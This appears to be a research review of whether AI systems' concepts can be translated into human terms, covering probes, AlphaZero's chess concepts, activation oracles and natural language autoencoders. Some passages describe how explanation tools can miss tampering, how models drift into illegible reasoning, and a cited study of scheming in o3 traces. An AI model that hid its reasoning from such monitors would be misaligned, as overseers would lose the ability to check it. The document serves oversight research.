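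These differences come from the method, because both autoencoders in each pair were trained on the same network, so they are not evidence that networks have alien concepts. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the network's predictions. The unstable features each contribute little, but together they reflect low-dimensional spaces that recur from run to run. For example, one run might describe a flat surface with axes running north and east, while the next uses north-east and north-west. Both runs describe the same surface, even though no axis in one matches an axis in the other.

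A translator then has to specify a concept's direction inside the space, as with the blends of a gear's speed and temperature. This takes more bits than choosing an entry from a fixed list, but the translator needs directions only for the things people ask about, and not everyone has to agree on a list.

### Comparisons with people

Agreement among networks would do little to help translation if they were converging on representations people don't share. Huh and colleagues cite several signs that people do share them. In one study, the distances between colours in language models resembled the distances people perceive, and the resemblance grew as the models got larger. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) turns this into a general test. If scale pushes models towards an ideal representation and brains share it, larger models should also match brains better.

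Studies have given conflicting answers on whether AI systems' concepts become more like human ones as the systems improve. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) measured how often vision models agree with people about which of three pictures is the odd one out. A model's choice is the picture left over once the two with the most similar embeddings are paired, so guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. Model size had essentially no effect on agreement, while training data and objective mattered much more. A linear transformation fitted to people's choices in one dataset improved agreement on others.

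As early image classifiers became more accurate, they also became better at predicting the activity of neurons in inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain that helps monkeys and people recognise objects. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) describes three experiments with recordings from monkeys in which more recent gains in accuracy went with worse predictions. The more accurate networks relied on different parts of the image from the ones the neurons responded to.

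Brain scans of people listening to stories gave the opposite result. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) found that predictions of brain activity based on language models improved steadily as the models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, by about 15% overall.

Reading times are simpler to compare because each word has a single number. A word's surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability a language model gives it in context. People generally take longer to read surprising words. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) tested 13 models from two families on two sets of reading times. Within each family, the better a model predicted text, the worse it predicted reading times. In a second paper that year, Oh and Schuler found that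 the fit was usually best after about two billion words or word fragments of training, far fewer than are used to train large models.

| Human or animal data | Models compared | Fit as the models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of the odd one out | Vision models of many sizes | Almost no effect of size |
| Recordings from monkeys' visual cortex | Image classifiers of rising accuracy | Worse |
| Brain scans during stories | Language models, 125 million to 30 billion parameters | Better by about 15% |
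| Reading times | 13 language models in two families | Worse |

The reading-time result has the shape of Hubinger's curve, with a peak followed by a decline, and the peak comes early because language models overtook people early. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) report in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* that even fairly small models beat people at guessing the next piece of a text. The decline can be explained without alien concepts. Oh and Schuler traced much of it to names. Suppose a large model has the same concept of a surname as a reader, but has memorised so many documents that it gives a rare surname a probability of one half, while the reader would give it one in a thousand. The model's surprisal is 1 bit and the reader's is about 10, so the model's surprisal predicts a short reading time for a word that in fact slows the reader down.

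One difference is that the brain studies predict a scan by fitting a weight to each of thousands of activations, and a larger network provides more activations to fit. The fit can improve because the human-like information is present somewhere in the network, even if the network also contains much that people don't share. This can't be the whole explanation, since studies of visual cortex fit weights too. The training objectives also differ. An image classifier gains accuracy from any pattern that separates the labels, whether or not an animal would notice it, while a language model has to reproduce the distinctions people make in writing.

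The more generous comparison is probably the relevant one for translation, because a direct translator can also choose what to read from the predictor, so the predictor doesn't need to resemble a person overall.

Several of these mismatches also shrink when researchers train models to reduce them. Linsley and colleagues added a penalty that pushed networks to use the parts of an image that people use, which improved the networks' predictions of the neurons. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained one model to imitate people's similarity judgements and used it to reorganise other vision models. The reorganised models matched people's judgements more closely on both broad categories and fine distinctions. They also performed better on several ordinary machine-learning tasks and on unfamiliar images.

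Cotra and Xu expected that requiring a predictor to use human concepts would make it worse, but here the requirement improved several models. This gives some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for photographs of everyday things. It isn't evidence that models converge on human concepts spontaneously, because the improvement came from data about people, and we can infer little from it about predictors that far exceed human ability.

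### Agreement inherited from human text

Language models learn from text in which people have already sorted the world into categories such as diamonds, robbers and rooms. A model that predicts this text well will represent those categories, even if a system trained without the text would have divided the world differently. Agreement between a language model's concepts and a person's may therefore show only that the model learned human concepts from the text.

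This problem also affects vision models, though less. People choose what to photograph, usually put a recognisable object near the middle, and label the images in many datasets. Koepke and colleagues think broad agreement between language and vision models is to be expected because their internet data overlap. Huh and colleagues concede that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

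Some measurements directly show the influence of language. In Huh and colleagues' tests, CLIP, a vision model trained to match pictures with captions, aligned with language models better than other vision models did. Its alignment fell after further training to sort pictures into categories. But vision and language models can align without being trained on matched pairs. On the better captions, Herbst and colleagues found more shared neighbours between separately trained vision and language models than between CLIP's image and text encoders.

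If the structure of the world produces the agreement, the agreement should persist in domains that people seldom describe, but there is little evidence about such domains. Alignment between language and audio models hardly rose with the language model's ability, though Koepke and colleagues suspect that terse captions may be responsible. Huh and colleagues say that robotics doesn't yet show the same convergence, and that systems built for one narrow purpose may never converge. The small networks trained on planetary orbits or modular addition had no human text to copy. Some used quantities familiar from physics, and others added numbers by a method very different from the one taught in school.

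The confound matters less for questions about today's language models, since a translator can use the shared concepts wherever they came from. It matters a great deal for forecasts, because concepts learned from people might fade once a system learns mainly from other things.

### Whether reinforcement learning loosens the tie

Reinforcement learning could cause a model's concepts to drift from human ones. After learning to predict text, many recent models practise on problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. The reward doesn't require the model to keep using the concepts it learned from people. A change is easiest to look for in the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before it answers.

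The Chinese AI company DeepSeek described an early case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of well-written reasoning. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed several languages. When DeepSeek rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, the traces became more readable and performance fell slightly. The worst-case argument predicts this kind of loss when a system is required to use human terms.

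Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 reasoning models and found passages that neither people nor other AI systems could follow, often just before a clear answer. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. The reasoning became less readable on harder questions. When a model had to answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy dropped by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable parts helped it answer correctly. But among many reasoning traces sampled for the same question, the less readable ones were no more likely to be right.

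Models can also come to use familiar words in new ways. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) quotes traces in which OpenAI's o3 uses words such as "watchers" and "vantage" in ways that ordinary English doesn't explain. A reader can often guess the meaning from context, so the model's vocabulary seems to have changed more than its concepts.

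All of this is direct evidence of what models write, but only indirect evidence of the concepts they use. A trace can become unreadable because nothing in training rewards good prose, even though the model's activations still represent the same numbers and objects. A trace can also stay fluent while the model's concepts change, so Claude's concepts could have changed even though its traces are readable.

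Koepke and colleagues repeated their trend test on the embeddings of models trained only to predict text. The recent models still departed from the earlier trend, so reinforcement learning can't be the main reason that alignment with vision levelled off. But the test doesn't show that reinforcement learning has no effect on concepts. The language models trained with it so far all started from human text, and they had already learned to sort the world as people do before reinforcement learning began.

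## Attempts to put a system's own concepts into human terms

If people could learn everything a predictor knows, they could judge the hard scenes themselves and wouldn't need a reporter to translate for them. Christiano and colleagues consider the most favourable version of this idea, in which trustworthy AI assistants automate science and explain the results. People could then label forms of tampering that nobody understands today, and a reporter that imitated today's people would mislabel them.

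They object that teaching people may take more computation than training the predictor did, because an assistant doing science, unlike gradient descent, is limited to changes that people can follow. In their protein example, an assistant that explains each fold might take far more computation to train than a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biology could then advance mainly through networks that predict well but nobody understands.

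Suppose the predictor takes 100 units of computation to train, and developers will use 10 more to get honest answers. If an assistant that can explain everything takes 500 units, the extra 10 will produce only a partial explanation. The reporter can then imitate a person who is as well informed as those 10 units allow, and it will miss any tampering that depends on what the explanation leaves out.

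These figures are invented, and Christiano and colleagues offer the protein example only as an intuition. They also argue that translation might take less work, because once the predictor exists, people can examine it instead of rediscovering what it has learned. They compare this to receiving the code of our universe from aliens who run it as a simulation. Civilisation might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules unaided. With the code, and a view of ourselves walking around inside the simulation, people might match its parts to everyday things within a few years. On a much smaller scale, researchers found the trigonometric method for modular addition by studying a network that already used it.

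### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero is a test case because it plays chess better than any person and learned by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the likely result, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tracked human concepts in the network over a million training steps and through its 20 blocks of layers.

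"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" uses linear probes to predict human chess concepts from the network's activations. Some of the concepts came from the scoring rules of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and 116 more were written for the study, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. A program computed the labels, so it was easy to give each probe up to 100,000 labelled positions. Training penalized probes for using many activations. Each block of the network has 16,384 activations, so a probe that used them all would take about 262,000 bits at 16 bits per weight. Accurate probes needed only a small fraction of the activations.

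Most of the concepts were unreadable at the start of training and became much easier to read from about 32,000 steps. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the longer first version of the study, reports that by 64,000 steps a probe halfway through the network explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. AlphaZero's relative values for the pieces also approached those in chess textbooks. This is good evidence that a learner can arrive at human concepts without human data, although the rules and pieces of chess already determine much of what there is to learn.

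A few concepts did become harder to read as AlphaZero improved.

| Concept, as Stockfish scores it | What happened |
|---|---|
| Threats | Became easier to read, then harder as play improved |
| Material (the value of the pieces, adjusted for the position) | Harder to read from later layers after 100,000 steps |
| Imbalance between the two sides' pieces | Readable from early layers but not from the last block |

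We would expect this pattern if concepts drift away from human ones at high ability, but there are less worrying explanations. In well-trained networks, all three concepts are easiest to read at an early layer. AlphaZero may compute them there, use them, and then either discard them or store them in a nonlinear form. A translator can still read them at the early layer.

Stockfish's threat score depends on both the threats on the board and how much weight Stockfish gives each one, so the probes may also have been testing whether AlphaZero shared that weighting. The probes could still detect more specific concepts, such as whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. AlphaZero may therefore represent the same threats but weight them differently.

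Some of the largest errors in a probe's estimates of Stockfish's overall score had a simple cause. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the estimate was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore a half-finished exchange of queens because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network has to take the capture into account.

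McGrath and colleagues measured how well human concepts can be read from AlphaZero, not how much of AlphaZero's knowledge those concepts cover. For most of the concepts, readability stopped improving by about the tenth block. The researchers also used a method that splits the activations into recurring patterns without human labels, but they couldn't explain most of the patterns it found in later layers.

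### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for what those human concepts leave out. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, which favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with sequences it had rejected. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's activations along which the preferred sequence scored higher than the rejected ones at every step, and they sought directions that used few activations.

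This produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers filtered by testing whether each one could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the fully trained version's move less than 20% of the time in positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Requiring a student that didn't already know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates, so that figure doesn't measure how many concepts can't be taught.

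The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if combinations of the activations from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than combinations of those from human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. At the layer they used most, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. "Novel" here means poorly represented in the network's activations on human games, so a grandmaster might already know a "novel" idea that seldom appears in play.

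Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each received about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They tried one set unaided, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, then tried a new set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
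| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but their counts appear to imply at least 0.3, so the gain is probably real but less certain than they suggest.

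In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away. The bishop then retreats to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then come out ahead by giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn's advance. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

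The improvement may not come entirely from learning the concepts. After seeing several of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level are less susceptible because they already search for such ideas. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped separate the two explanations. The scores may also understate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, reports that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but then chose another.

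The experiment also gives some evidence that a concept takes much less effort to teach than to discover. The student network needed 50 passes through a small set of examples to reach a level that AlphaZero had reached only after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of training through self-play, and the grandmasters improved after studying 12 to 16 positions. But the student was a version of AlphaZero, the people were among the best players in the world, and the filters had removed any concept that the student couldn't learn. We can't infer how much effort it would take to teach the concepts that failed the filters, or to teach an ordinary player.

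### New words for a machine's concepts

The grandmasters learned to find moves without a definition of any concept. Schut and colleagues roughly describe one concept as piece manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. Any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like ideas people already have, so the concept may need a new word.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) treats understanding AI as a problem of communication between humans and machines that have different concepts. It proposes coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want machines to use. These words should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey precise information.

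Researchers coin a word by adding one entry to a language model's vocabulary. The entry is a list of numbers, and training on examples of the concept adjusts only those numbers. A list of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up about 65,000 bits, as much as a linear probe of the same width. Hewitt and colleagues trained one word that controlled the length of a model's replies and another that made them more varied.

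In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and other colleagues trained new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the model what each word meant. To check an explanation, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. Some explanations contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that human readers would think unrelated to the concept but that still produced similar behaviour.

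This check shows that an explanation works on the model, but not that a person would understand it. The concepts in these experiments also came from people, who already knew what the new words should mean. A short name for an unfamiliar concept would avoid repeating a long definition, but a person would still have to learn the definition once. The number of bits in the model's vocabulary entry doesn't measure that effort, which for the grandmasters meant working through a set of difficult puzzles.

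### Models that answer questions about activations

Language models already have a vocabulary that people understand, so researchers have trained them to describe activations in ordinary prose. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. An activation oracle is in effect a reporter for language models. Its training data combine conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks and a task of predicting the text around an activation. Adding more kinds of data consistently improved performance.

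They tested the oracles on activations very different from those in training. One test, similar to Cywiński and colleagues' secret-word experiment, used a model fine-tuned to play the guessing game Taboo. Given the model's activations, the oracle could state the aim of the game and the secret word, "tree".

An oracle is a large language model. If it is as big as the model whose activations it reads, storing it doubles the size of the system, and a long answer can take more computation than producing the activation did. A linear probe needs far less storage and computation but answers only one fixed question. The accuracy of an oracle's answers also doesn't measure how much of the activation it can report, because accuracy covers only the questions it was asked.

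*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know from the source text. An oracle can therefore score well by reporting only what the text reveals, which is the same problem as with the SmartVault's labels. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) uses the term "text inversion" for when an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation, then answers as a reader of that text would.

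Suppose a model reads a guard's statement that the diamond is safe, and its activations also show that it has detected a contradiction in the statement. An oracle that uses text inversion recovers the guard's words and answers that the diamond is safe. The human simulator does something very similar with the camera footage. The oracle's answer is fluent and comes from the activations, but it omits the contradiction the model detected.

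The Taboo test avoids part of this problem, because the secret word never appears in the conversation. But the model's hints are meant to help someone guess the word, so an oracle that recovered enough of them might guess "tree" too. A stricter test would use a secret that leaves no clues in the text.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* partly addresses these weaknesses with better conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and text the model itself wrote. According to the paper, the largest future gains will likely come from a better unsupervised training task, one that doesn't depend on answers people supply.

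### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Natural language autoencoders use such a task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model they explain, and reinforcement learning trains them together to reduce the average of

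‖h − r(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description and r(z) is the rebuilt activation. The formula adds up the squared errors over all the numbers in the activation. Nobody has to label anything, because the original activation serves as the correct answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the method as a way to turn Claude's thoughts into text.

The verbalizer saves labels but uses more computation. It writes one word fragment at a time, and each fragment takes a pass through a full-sized model, so a 150-fragment description of a single activation, at one layer and one position in the text, takes about 150 passes. Explaining every activation this way would far exceed Christiano and colleagues' limit of a little extra computation, though people could use it only for the activations that matter most.

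The description can't contain the whole activation. If the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, 150 fragments carry at most about 2,500 bits, and ordinary English carries much less. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes about 65,500. Activations contain a lot of redundancy, so a short description might still capture most of what distinguishes one from another. A natural measure is the share of variation explained,

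1 − reconstruction error / total variation

If activations have a squared distance of 100 from their average and 40 from the versions rebuilt from the descriptions, the descriptions explain 60% of the variation.

Even if the reconstruction captured a high share of the variation in the activations, the descriptions might leave out what people want to know. For example, a direction that records whether somebody has tampered with a camera might account for 0.1% of the variation. Omitting it would barely affect the reconstruction, and the verbalizer could earn a much larger reward by describing the topic and style of the text.

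Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help people uncover something hidden. They gave the autoencoders to AI agents trying to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without autoencoders, and could succeed even without access to the data that had made the model misaligned. Their success is better evidence than fluent prose, because researchers had planted the fault and could check the answer. The researchers also used independent methods to confirm findings from their audits of real models.

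### Descriptions that identify an activation but misdescribe it

*From Correlation to Cause* notes that the descriptions also make verifiably false claims about the text the model has read, and that the rate of these claims doesn't fall with training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that as training continued, the descriptions became more useful for predicting what the model would do, but they also included more unsupported details and were less well written.

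False details can remain in a description because it only has to distinguish one activation from others. Suppose a description makes 20 independent yes-or-no claims, each of which fits half of all activations. If one claim is false, the right activation matches the other 19. An activation chosen at random matches about 10, and only about one in 50,000 matches 19 or more. The reconstructor can therefore find nearly the right activation, even if the false claim is the only one a person cares about.

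*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 40 conversations. For each one, a model standing in for a monitor scored the true account of an activation against eight alternatives. The true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives described other activations. When they were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified, it scored higher in only 56–64% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. The descriptions contained plenty of information about each conversation, but it was little help in telling whether a particular claim was true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title and discusses the implications for safety checks.

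Training the two models together also creates a risk that words will lose their ordinary meanings, because the reward depends on whether the reconstructor can use the words, not on whether they keep those meanings. If the verbalizer mentioned a Tuesday whenever a text was formal, the reconstructor could learn to treat "Tuesday" as a sign of formality. Starting both models as copies of a language model makes ordinary meanings likely at first, but the meanings can drift further with longer training.

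Chen traces part of the confabulation to using a single rebuilt activation. With squared error, the reconstructor does best by outputting the average of all activations that fit a description, and two quite different descriptions can have the same average. Suppose an activation is one number. One description fits −1 and +1 equally often. Another fits 0 three quarters of the time, and −2 and +2 an eighth of the time each. The reconstructor outputs 0 for both, with an average squared error of 1. If the true value is +1, the second description is wrong but gets the same reward as the first.

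Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description, so it can give the first description a higher score. On models from the Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families, it kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of confabulation and poor writing.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) test the descriptions on tasks where the text alone could mislead a reader. The descriptions must reveal knowledge the model hasn't stated, whether a hint misled it, or that it made something up without disclosing it. Using activations from several layers and positions improved the results, and Bazzani and Mossing's changes also reduced the number of false claims. Scores on every test improved early in training, but extended training could lower some of them. A lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't reliably indicate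 a more truthful description.

The measured rates of false claims leave out claims about the model's unstated conclusions, which are the hardest to check because researchers can't compare them with the input. A verbalizer that stated only what any reader of the text would expect could score very well on factual accuracy without telling people anything new. Tests with planted secrets help researchers check claims about unstated conclusions, but researchers can plant only secrets they already understand.

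### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

A translation could instead start from the concepts the model can put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic take this approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), using a tool they built called the Jacobian lens. It is named after the Jacobian, a table of how a small change in each input affects each output. As Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, the lens measures how an activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts, and uses these effects to identify the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". The method doesn't need a second language model to write an explanation, so it avoids the plausible details that the verbalizer tends to add.

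Global workspace theory holds that a small part of what the human brain processes becomes available for reporting and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a person who can describe a plan to go shopping but not the adjustments that keep their posture steady. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something similar. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, whose research inspired much of the comparison, describe the reportable part of a model's processing as lying within a band of intermediate layers.

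The reportable part is small, and most of the model's processing lies outside it, which limits what the lens can translate. If a model has to reason deliberately about tampering with a camera, the relevant concepts may well pass through the reportable part, and the lens could find them without anyone asking the right question. But a correlation that the model uses automatically might never appear there, so the lens would tend to miss the messy structure that most worries Christiano and colleagues.

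A model can also be ready to output a statement that it doesn't represent as true. The model fine-tuned to answer as Bob is ready to output 25 + 31 = 66, although probes in its middle layers can still find the correct answer. A lens that reads what a model is about to output could accurately report Bob's wrong answer. To recover the truth, researchers would also need to know whether the model was using a concept to work out what had happened or to predict what someone would say about it.
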